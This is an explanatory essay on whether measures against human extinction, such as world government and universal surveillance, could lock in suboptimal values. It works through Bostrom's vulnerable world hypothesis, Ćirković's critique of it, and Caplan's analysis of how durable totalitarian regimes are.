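# Whether reducing extinction risk can increase the risk of locking in a suboptimal value system

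## Extinction, existential catastrophe and lock-in: what the question asks

Philosophers who study the long-term future worry that humanity could die out, or that it could survive under values that keep the future worse than it needs to be. Some of the strongest measures against extinction, such as a world government with coercive power or surveillance of everyone, would also give a few people or institutions the means to lock in their own values for a very long time. Judging when this tradeoff exists and when it is worth making requires ethics and political theory as much as technological forecasting.

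*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Advanced bioweapons exist, and small terrorist groups could use them to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would end the danger from bioterrorism, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and put citizens under tighter authoritarian control that nobody could later loosen. As a result, civilisation would be somewhat worse at every future time.

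### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out and leaves no successors it would recognise as its own. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts by defining extinction as the end of the human species, then refines that definition. Every species ends eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe must be premature extinction. It need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else or gave way to other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. Descendants on other planets count as survival, but an unrelated alien civilisation does not make up for our loss. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

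Even extinction in this sense may not leave our part of the universe empty. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, provided that most other mammals survive. If none did, it estimates around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region instead. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. The probabilities are guesses, but the argument behind them is sound. Anyone who wants humans in particular to survive is already judging that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements, and so cannot consistently say that comparing the values of distant civilisations is hopeless.

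Existential risk is the wider notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or that threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible).
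- Permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- Flawed realization, where humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It achieves only a small part of the value open to it and cannot feasibly put this right.
- Subsequent ruination, where a good start later goes permanently wrong.

A protective world government could fall into more than one class. Bostrom mentions that stagnation could result from a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A regime that welcomed technology but then wasted it would be a flawed realization. He points out that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while the other two classes depend on a value judgement. People could therefore agree on everything a world government would do and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

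In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts the same catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Dystopia*, Ord further divides dystopias into undesired ones, which none of the people living under them want, enforced ones, which some want, and desired ones, which most want. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar example of an enforced dystopia.

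The desired kind of lock-in may be the more serious worry. Forethought argues that a dictator with very advanced AI could design later generations to approve of the regime, and would then not need to watch or coerce them. Desired lock-in could also happen without bad faith. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.

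### Lock-in of values

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could keep institutions stable for millions of years. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. Uncertainty here means that of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations like ours.

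Extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. So is the departure of many independent groups of space colonists in different directions, if this makes global coordination permanently infeasible and so locks in division.

Value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of powerful people and institutions. Before lock-in, they might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for lock-in that eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

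Ord had called a civilisation locked in when its key aspects are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this because it requires someone to say who is able to change what. Ord's definition leaves out a dictator who could revise the constitution tomorrow but never will, because change remains possible. Forethought regards such cases as central, so it adopts the newer definition. That definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. It also gives no exact point at which ordinary historical influence becomes lock-in, since "notable" uncertainty and "much smaller" sets come in degrees.

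Lock-in can be good. People might want to make basic human rights permanent, and some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold later. Lock-in is a problem when the values are suboptimal, meaning that a future governed by them would be worse than it could feasibly be. This definition is broad and probably covers every value system that anyone holds today. How far the values fall short, and whether the people living under them can still find and correct the mistake, matter much more than whether the values fall short at all.

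### The singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A strong world government is one form of singleton, but a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

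A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also includes a moral code. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, joining becomes a matter of self-interest and the code could spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world, it is a singleton even without a capital city or head of state. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

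Forming a singleton and locking in values are different events. A world republic would be a singleton, but it could let its citizens change its values for as long as it lasted. Conversely, Forethought describes treaties that two countries' AI systems enforce indefinitely. These could fix important terms without either country dominating the other, though Bostrom's broad definition might count the treaty itself as a singleton.

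Extinction risk and lock-in are still closely connected through what Bostrom calls a singleton. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races that could end in extinction. His later vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some technologies would almost certainly devastate any civilisation without far stronger policing and global governance, which makes that ability seem necessary for survival. But a singleton also removes the ordinary checks on failure. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers can copy more successful neighbours. None of this can happen if the only state goes bad. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable, though he also thinks a good one might deliberately keep different societies within it to reduce the danger.

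### Drastic and moderate losses

The kind of conflict the governments face depends on how bad the locked-in future is. If the world government becomes a permanent tyranny in which almost everything of value disappears, that is an existential catastrophe. The governments are then choosing between two existential risks, one from terrorists and one from the protection against them, and they can compare the total existential risk under each option.

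Now suppose the new regime makes the future permanently but only moderately worse. This is no longer an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the loss is not drastic. Anyone who considers only existential risk, as Bostrom's rule of thumb Maxipok recommends, will count the fall in extinction risk but not this loss, even if it lasted a billion years.

The threshold for a "drastic" loss is unclear. In a forum discussion of a survey, *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future...*, one participant treated the loss of a tenth of the future's value as an existential catastrophe. Another replied that some would regard keeping nine tenths as close to a complete success, and that respondents might have put the threshold at 30% or 50%. Greaves instead suggests defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This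 benchmark depends on the judgement that extinction is enormously bad, which some people whose theories give strong priority to reducing suffering dispute. They may still dread a permanent tyranny, in which case a measure that lowers the chance of extinction but raises the chance of tyranny looks bad to them.

Greaves notes that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover can be certain that it was one, because the regime might still fall. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes a definition based on expected value, under which a takeover that is very likely to be permanent can count as a catastrophe when it occurs. This definition suits the world-government case better, because the governments have to decide before they know how long the regime will last.

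### Two senses of "increase"

Reducing extinction risk can make bad lock-in more likely in two different ways, which people who discuss the subject often conflate. Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and 20% of the futures in which it survives end with bad values locked in. A measure then raises the chance of survival to 90%.

| | Extinction | Survival with bad lock-in | Good outcome |
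|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Measure leaves lock-in at 20% of surviving futures | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Measure raises lock-in to 30% of surviving futures | 10% | 27% | 63% |

In the middle row, bad lock-in rises from 16% to 18% because survival is more likely, which makes every kind of surviving future more likely. Good outcomes also rise, from 64% to 72%. Any measure that saves humanity increases the risk of lock-in in this sense, including deflecting an asteroid. This is a reason against survival only if one expects surviving futures to be worse than nothing on average. With these numbers, that would require a bad future to be more than four times as bad as a good one is good.

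In the bottom row, the measure itself makes lock-in more likely, as a world government with sweeping powers might. This second sense is the disputed one. The measure raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points but lowers the chance of a good outcome from 64% to 63%.

Even if a measure makes good outcomes less likely, it can still raise the expected value of the future. In this example, the measure does slight harm if a locked-in future is worth nothing. If a locked-in future is worth half as much as a good one, the measure does much more good than harm, because the additional futures in which humanity survives have some value. The measure breaks even if a locked-in future is worth about one eleventh as much as a good one.

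Both senses appear in the replies to *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk* (Jacy, 2016), a forum post that gave the name "quality risk" to the danger of a very large civilisation that is not very good. A reader asked how reducing other existential risks could increase quality risk. One answer used the first sense, saying that if the far future is bad in expectation, then preventing existential catastrophe necessarily raises quality risk. Another used the second, pointing to surveillance and moves towards a singleton.

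Trammell (2018) complicates the first sense in *Which World Gets Saved* by noting that the futures a measure rescues may not be typical. An asteroid would destroy peaceful and violent worlds alike, but preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds whose people are prone to war. Suppose that half of the ten points of survival gained in the example end in bad lock-in. The share of surviving futures with bad lock-in then rises from 20% to about 23%, even though the measure hasn't spoiled any future that would have gone well without it. The overall chance of a good outcome still rises, to 69%. This kind of selection cannot lower that chance, whereas a world government could, because it also changes the futures humanity would have had anyway. One commenter objected that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are weak evidence of how violent a world is.

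Some measures that reduce extinction risk do not make lock-in more likely. A war between major powers could end in extinction, and Bostrom observes that such wars might instead end permanently through conquest, which would leave the victor able to impose its values on everyone. Preventing the war lowers both risks. Research on making AI friendly may also lower both, as Jacy suggests, because it could reduce the chance of extinction and affect which future humanity gets if it survives.

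## The argument that survival may require global policing

The governments in the bioweapons case face a hard choice only if nothing milder than a strong world government would stop the terrorists. Whether anyone will really face such a choice depends on what people invent and how hard it is to prevent its misuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that humanity may be able to survive some inventions only with worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance.

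Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

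Bostrom's main illustration begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not then have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder about the reason for it, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate batteries and window panes, but broken glass would still lie everywhere. In the better of the two outcomes Bostrom describes, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids. In the worse one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody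 can build another bomb.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
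- Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. This would be worse than anything in modern history. Bostrom points out that 15% is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. But 15% is far short of extinction, since about seven billion of the eight billion people now alive would survive.

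He chose a low threshold because he wanted to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He thinks even people who distrust their governments would accept much more surveillance if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but the paper is mostly about the weaker one.

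Evidence that technology will one day kill a billion people is not enough to justify accepting a bad regime that would last for millions of years. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15% of humanity might recover within decades or centuries, whereas such a regime could do far more harm than the disaster it prevented. Weighing extinction against lock-in requires the stronger version of the argument, in which technology threatens human extinction.

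### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What would help in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have both the means and an incentive to cause devastation | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
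| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets" | More caution before using it |

The danger from easy mass destruction depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom argues that among billions of people, a few will always want to carry out such an attack, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

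States that prefer peace may still have reason to attack if they can safely strike first. During the Cold War, missile submarines allowed each superpower to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain much by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Each side would then have reason to strike before the other did.

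He imagines a worse form of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and the temperature rises by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The combined emissions of drivers and farmers would then devastate civilisation, although no single driver or farmer could do so alone.

The accidental kind has a near precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the earlier calculation had been wrong instead, life on Earth would have ended. Bostrom's clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into "strange matter", which physicists consider extremely unlikely.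 He reserves this class for cases where even well-coordinated leaders would go ahead because they misjudge the risk, a mistake that a world government could also make.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and governance

There are four general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police people extremely effectively, and establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two can give only limited protection.

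Stopping all technological development would require halting almost all inventive activity everywhere. It would also amount to permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom instead favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This can delay the danger, but it cannot solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

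If mass destruction became easy, changing people's motives would do little to prevent it. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would cause such destruction if they could, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a given technology would require. One person with the right pathogen might be enough, while nuclear bombs might take hundreds of people. If the required number is between one and a million, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the range spans six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of destroyers is a shift of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 5% of that range. If the range spans only three orders of magnitude, the shift is about 10%.

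Greater altruism has a similar problem when the damage comes from many small acts. Suppose most people would resist a harmful act that saved them up to 1% of their income, and doubling their altruism raised that limit to 2%. The change would prevent disaster only if the act saved them between 1% and 2%. Changing motives looks more promising when only a few states matter. For example, a safe first strike would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

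More specific measures also have gaps. Censorship cannot stop other scientists from rediscovering a secret. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass, and the threat of punishment does not deter people willing to die. Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and global governance offer general protection.

Some dangers require both domestic policing and global governance. A state that perfectly controlled its own citizens could still launch a first strike, and stronger domestic control might even make war worse, since modern states fought the bloodiest wars with the help of efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to monitor its population closely or find some equally reliable safeguard. Bostrom says that other states could not accept a refusal, even from a country whose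 constitution guaranteed privacy. He adds that, for this argument, the enforcer could be either a treaty organisation or a superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency.

### The wearable monitor

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", giving its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a human "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs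 them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about US$140 per person per year. For eight billion people, the total would be about US$1.1 trillion. The US$140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, and he does not derive it from the costs of equipment and staff. The number of staff needed would depend heavily on the rate of false alarms. Even one false alarm per person per year would give the officers about 22 million recordings to review every day.

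Bostrom also suggests that the system could pay for itself by almost eliminating many ordinary crimes. The rest of his argument, however, supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. A system that covers its costs through everyday law enforcement has much wider powers, and many of the laws it enforces will be controversial.

He does not think governments could safely wait for a black ball before building such a system. Building it would take years, while a scientific paper and a careless blog post might leave only hours or days to respond. Governments could build the system early and keep it on standby, though he concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, the system might require permission from several independent parties to operate and show each official only the information needed for a particular decision.

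Bostrom also argues that a surveillance project need not increase the risk of totalitarianism, because a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one that governments would otherwise rush into during a crisis. This is reasonable if a crash programme is likely anyway. But an emergency government could also take over the careful system, which would be more effective than one built in a hurry.

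### What the argument claims

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Other reasons could outweigh it, and he offers no overall judgement. Critics have wrongly accused him of arguing that today's world needs extreme surveillance.

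He lists several of those other reasons himself. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and could let an intolerant majority control every part of life. People who know they are being recorded might become blander and more guarded. A harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and end political progress. Such a government would be remote from its citizens, so it might also become rigid or drift from the public interest.

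*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, also defends Bostrom against misreadings. Ćirković says that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat, and that something like the panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky enough.

The misreading is still understandable, because Bostrom's summary of policy implications says that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. His conclusion also urges influential readers to consider that only fundamental changes may give general protection. He says almost nothing about how likely or severe the dangers of surveillance are because, he says, people already know about them. His paper therefore covers only one side of the comparison, and drawing a policy from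 it would require assessing those dangers as well.

### Whether the urn contains a black ball

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence against the hypothesis, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people have made a billion inventions without drawing a black ball, and each had the same tiny chance of being one. If they had an even chance of getting this far, their chance of surviving the next three billion would be one in eight. A risk too small to notice in the past could therefore become serious if people invented much faster. Future inventions may also be riskier than past ones, and Bostrom singles out synthetic biology as a field that could suddenly give individuals the means to cause mass destruction.

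On the other hand, the absence of disasters at Bostrom's threshold is better evidence against his main hypothesis than the absence of extinction is against the stronger version. People often distrust the absence of extinction as evidence because nobody would survive to observe extinction, so anyone looking back on human history will find that it hasn't happened. This objection has little force against the absence of these lesser disasters, because most people would survive one and remember it.

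People who want to destroy civilisation are also rare. Most terrorists have some other goal, such as territory or a change of government, and states can sometimes negotiate with them. The few who want destruction for its own sake may be isolated and not very competent, which may partly explain why there have been so few catastrophic attacks. This is much less reassuring when a technology requires little competence, and it doesn't apply to the risk of a first strike by a frightened government.

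A more optimistic argument is that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen without mass surveillance. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, fast research on many fronts makes people more likely to find it in time. Political freedom would then reduce the danger by letting many people search independently, whereas a world government that banned the wrong research would delay the antidote for everyone.

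The weakness of this argument is that an antidote protects no one until people have it. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. Even if scientists invented both on the same day, the pathogen could kill most of humanity before the vaccine was ready. A defender could reply that a vaccine counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and quick enough to prevent this, but then there is no good reason to assume that every dangerous technology has an antidote.

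Ćirković thinks the urn is a poor model of invention. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, so researchers could map their connections, much as strategy games show players a "tech tree". Governments could then identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without replacing every part, because he knows how the parts fit together and which tend to fail. Bostrom partly anticipates the point by allowing that the balls' textures might give clues to their colours.

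A partial map would help, but making one is harder than the comparison with a mechanic suggests. Mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars, whereas we have no examples of civilisations that destroyed themselves with a black ball. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on people who say that mapping is impossible. But a government that relied on the map instead of other defences would need strong evidence that the map was complete, since one missing branch could be fatal. The map would also show people who want to destroy civilisation where to look for the means. Bostrom notes that risk assessment in general can increase risk in this way.

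### Whether the policing would work

Even if a black ball exists, a surveillance system protects humanity only if it covers almost everyone and stops almost every attack. Otherwise, attackers could move to a country that did not take part, and a pathogen released there would spread to all the others. Partial coverage might still help if the participating countries shared what they learned about suspects.

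The accuracy the system needs depends on the weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and one in a million would be about 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the system stopped 99.9% of attempts, eight would succeed. Civilisation could probably survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a pathogen, each of which could kill billions. To bring the expected number of successful attacks below 0.1, the system would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. Governments that trusted the system might also neglect their other defences.

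High accuracy could also require treating innocent people harshly. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

The operators are also a danger. If surveillance blocked other ways of causing a catastrophe, malicious people would have a strong reason to seek jobs inside the system. Governments that had already paid for the equipment would be tempted to use it against protesters. Democratic consent might restrain them, but it would be hard to get, because each person would lose privacy every day for a small reduction in their own risk.

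Even honest and competent surveillance with public consent would slow moral progress, which matters for the long-term future. People often develop unpopular ideas in private before they are willing to defend them, and some of those ideas turn out to be moral improvements. It is unclear how large this effect would be. People have adapted to security cameras in public places, but these are much less intrusive than a microphone worn around the neck.

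A world government might also fail to use its power to prevent a disaster. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the first-strike problem trivial, because the authority could prohibit such attacks. But many governments keep wasteful farm subsidies they could abolish, because the people who benefit are better organised than those who pay. A world government would have its own interest groups, as well as reasons to keep dangerous weapons. Bostrom suggests that it might retain a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking away.

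Governments have also carried out many of history's worst massacres against their own populations. Bostrom treats regimes that jointly devastate civilisation in this way as a special case of vulnerability. He could reply that such a government would not be "effective" in his sense. This reply saves the argument, but it also shows how little we can learn from it about any government that people could actually create.

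Surveillance could also reduce some of the political risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it could expose coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. This would protect against seizures of power by outsiders, but not by the people who run the surveillance. The paper also suggests that rapid growth driven by AI could make a world government more likely. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than everyone else combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage technological change and avoid a race. Only the second route would give other countries a say in the government's design from the start.

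### Whether policing would create more destroyers

Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

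If Ćirković is right, policing could set off a vicious circle. Heavier surveillance would make society more totalitarian, this would turn more people into potential destroyers, and governments would respond with still more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising potential destroyers. But the evidence for the effect is thin. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about the nihilism and cynicism that totalitarian regimes encourage, and he does not measure how many people any regime has driven to want the end of civilisation.

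The effect would also have to be large to defeat the purpose of policing. If surveillance stopped 99% of attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to bring successful attacks back to their original level. Bostrom reasons that halving the residual would reduce the risk only modestly, and by the same reasoning doubling it would increase the risk only modestly. Ćirković's remedy has the same limitation. He replies that even easy mass destruction probably requires some minimum number of coordinated people, so changes in their number could matter a great deal near that minimum.

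In the novel, the army recruits Ye for her scientific talent, and she sends her message from a secret military base. One radical with that kind of access could do more harm than thousands of people whom the system watches from outside.

### Narrower defences

Bostrom recommends starting with more limited measures. Governments could license amateur work in biology, check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and track dangerous materials and equipment. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Better disease monitoring, public health services and air filters would help whether an outbreak was deliberate or natural. Control of materials has a fairly good record with nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and Bostrom says no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

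Surveillance could also be narrower. Bostrom mentions a version of the panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. If police want to know which phones were near several crime scenes, cryptographic software can find the numbers that appear in every set of records without revealing the rest.

Bostrom objects that each of these measures protects against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while. This is true almost by definition for the most extreme cases. If we assume a technology that lets ordinary people destroy civilisation with common materials, and that devastates the world by default, we have already assumed that the usual vaccines and controls will fail. That assumption is not evidence of how likely such a technology is. Only the risk that would remain after governments had taken the narrower measures can justify the additional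 dangers of universal surveillance, and Bostrom does not estimate that risk.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar problem for a world with very advanced AI. Citing Bostrom, it lists as an open research question how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable. It also asks how to avoid lock-in and authoritarianism. It suggests that if a national AI project in the United States succeeded, people could leave the question of minimal intervention to future superintelligent systems. By then, however, one country might already have the power to intervene everywhere, and the others would have to trust it to intervene less if the systems concluded that it should.

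## How surveillance and a single world power could make values permanent

A government with no rivals that watched every citizen could do great harm for decades, but its values would become permanent only if it also escaped the causes that ended or changed every earlier government. How long a world government created to prevent extinction could last therefore depends on why earlier regimes ended and which of those causes would still operate.

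### Why past regimes ended

*The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines these causes. Caplan studies totalitarian regimes, which try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. They typically have an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under one leader, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. None of the three stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

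Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years. Hitler had no serious opponents at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have remained dictator for life if he had avoided the war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. The leaders who removed him were stricter, but they grew old, and the party found it increasingly hard to replace them with reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping took over after a short power struggle and moved towards a market economy.

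Popular revolt and economic failure explain less about why communist regimes reformed than one might expect. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty mattered mainly because officials could compare their country with richer and freer ones. The most senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many of them lost faith in the system.

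Caplan concludes that totalitarian states face a dilemma, because openness corrupts the next generation of leaders and isolation weakens the state. A regime can prevent that corruption by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them, until they can remove it at little risk to themselves. Finnveden and colleagues mention a milder case, in which Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

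Values also change without any crisis. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Children grow up with somewhat different values from their parents, which keeps changing what voters in a democracy want.

Caplan draws on very few cases, and he concedes that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc is basically one data point. He also limits his argument to totalitarian states. Ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted much better, because many of them provide enough prosperity that their officials can visit other countries without becoming demoralised. If so, a moderately bad regime may be harder to dislodge than a terrible one. The world government in the bioweapons case makes civilisation only somewhat worse, so it belongs to the more durable kind.

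### A world without rivals

A totalitarian world government would escape Caplan's dilemma. No foreign army could defeat it, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. It could stagnate without falling behind rivals. Stagnation might even help it, because a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime.

A few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would have much of the same protection. Each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies, and wars between them would help keep their followers loyal. They would be at risk if one state liberalised and made the others look bad, which becomes more likely as the number of states grows.

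Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one, that is, if there is a single world government. The 25% is more informative than the gap between these two figures, because a world totalitarian government could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today.

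Caplan's figures also imply at most a 20% chance that the number of countries will fall to one, since a quarter of 20% is the whole 5%. He admits he is guessing.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replies that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of decaying, and that no free country would then remain as a safety valve. When he posted highlights of the argument on Econlib (2005), an economics website, two readers debated this. One argued that a planned constitution could balance powers against each other, and that a would-be despot would lack the foreign enemy whom despots usually invoke. The other answered that governments readily ignore constitutions, and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere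 else to go. Foreign enemies have been useful to despots, as the first reader says, but terrorists can serve the same purpose, and a world government that exists because of bioterrorism could always invoke them.

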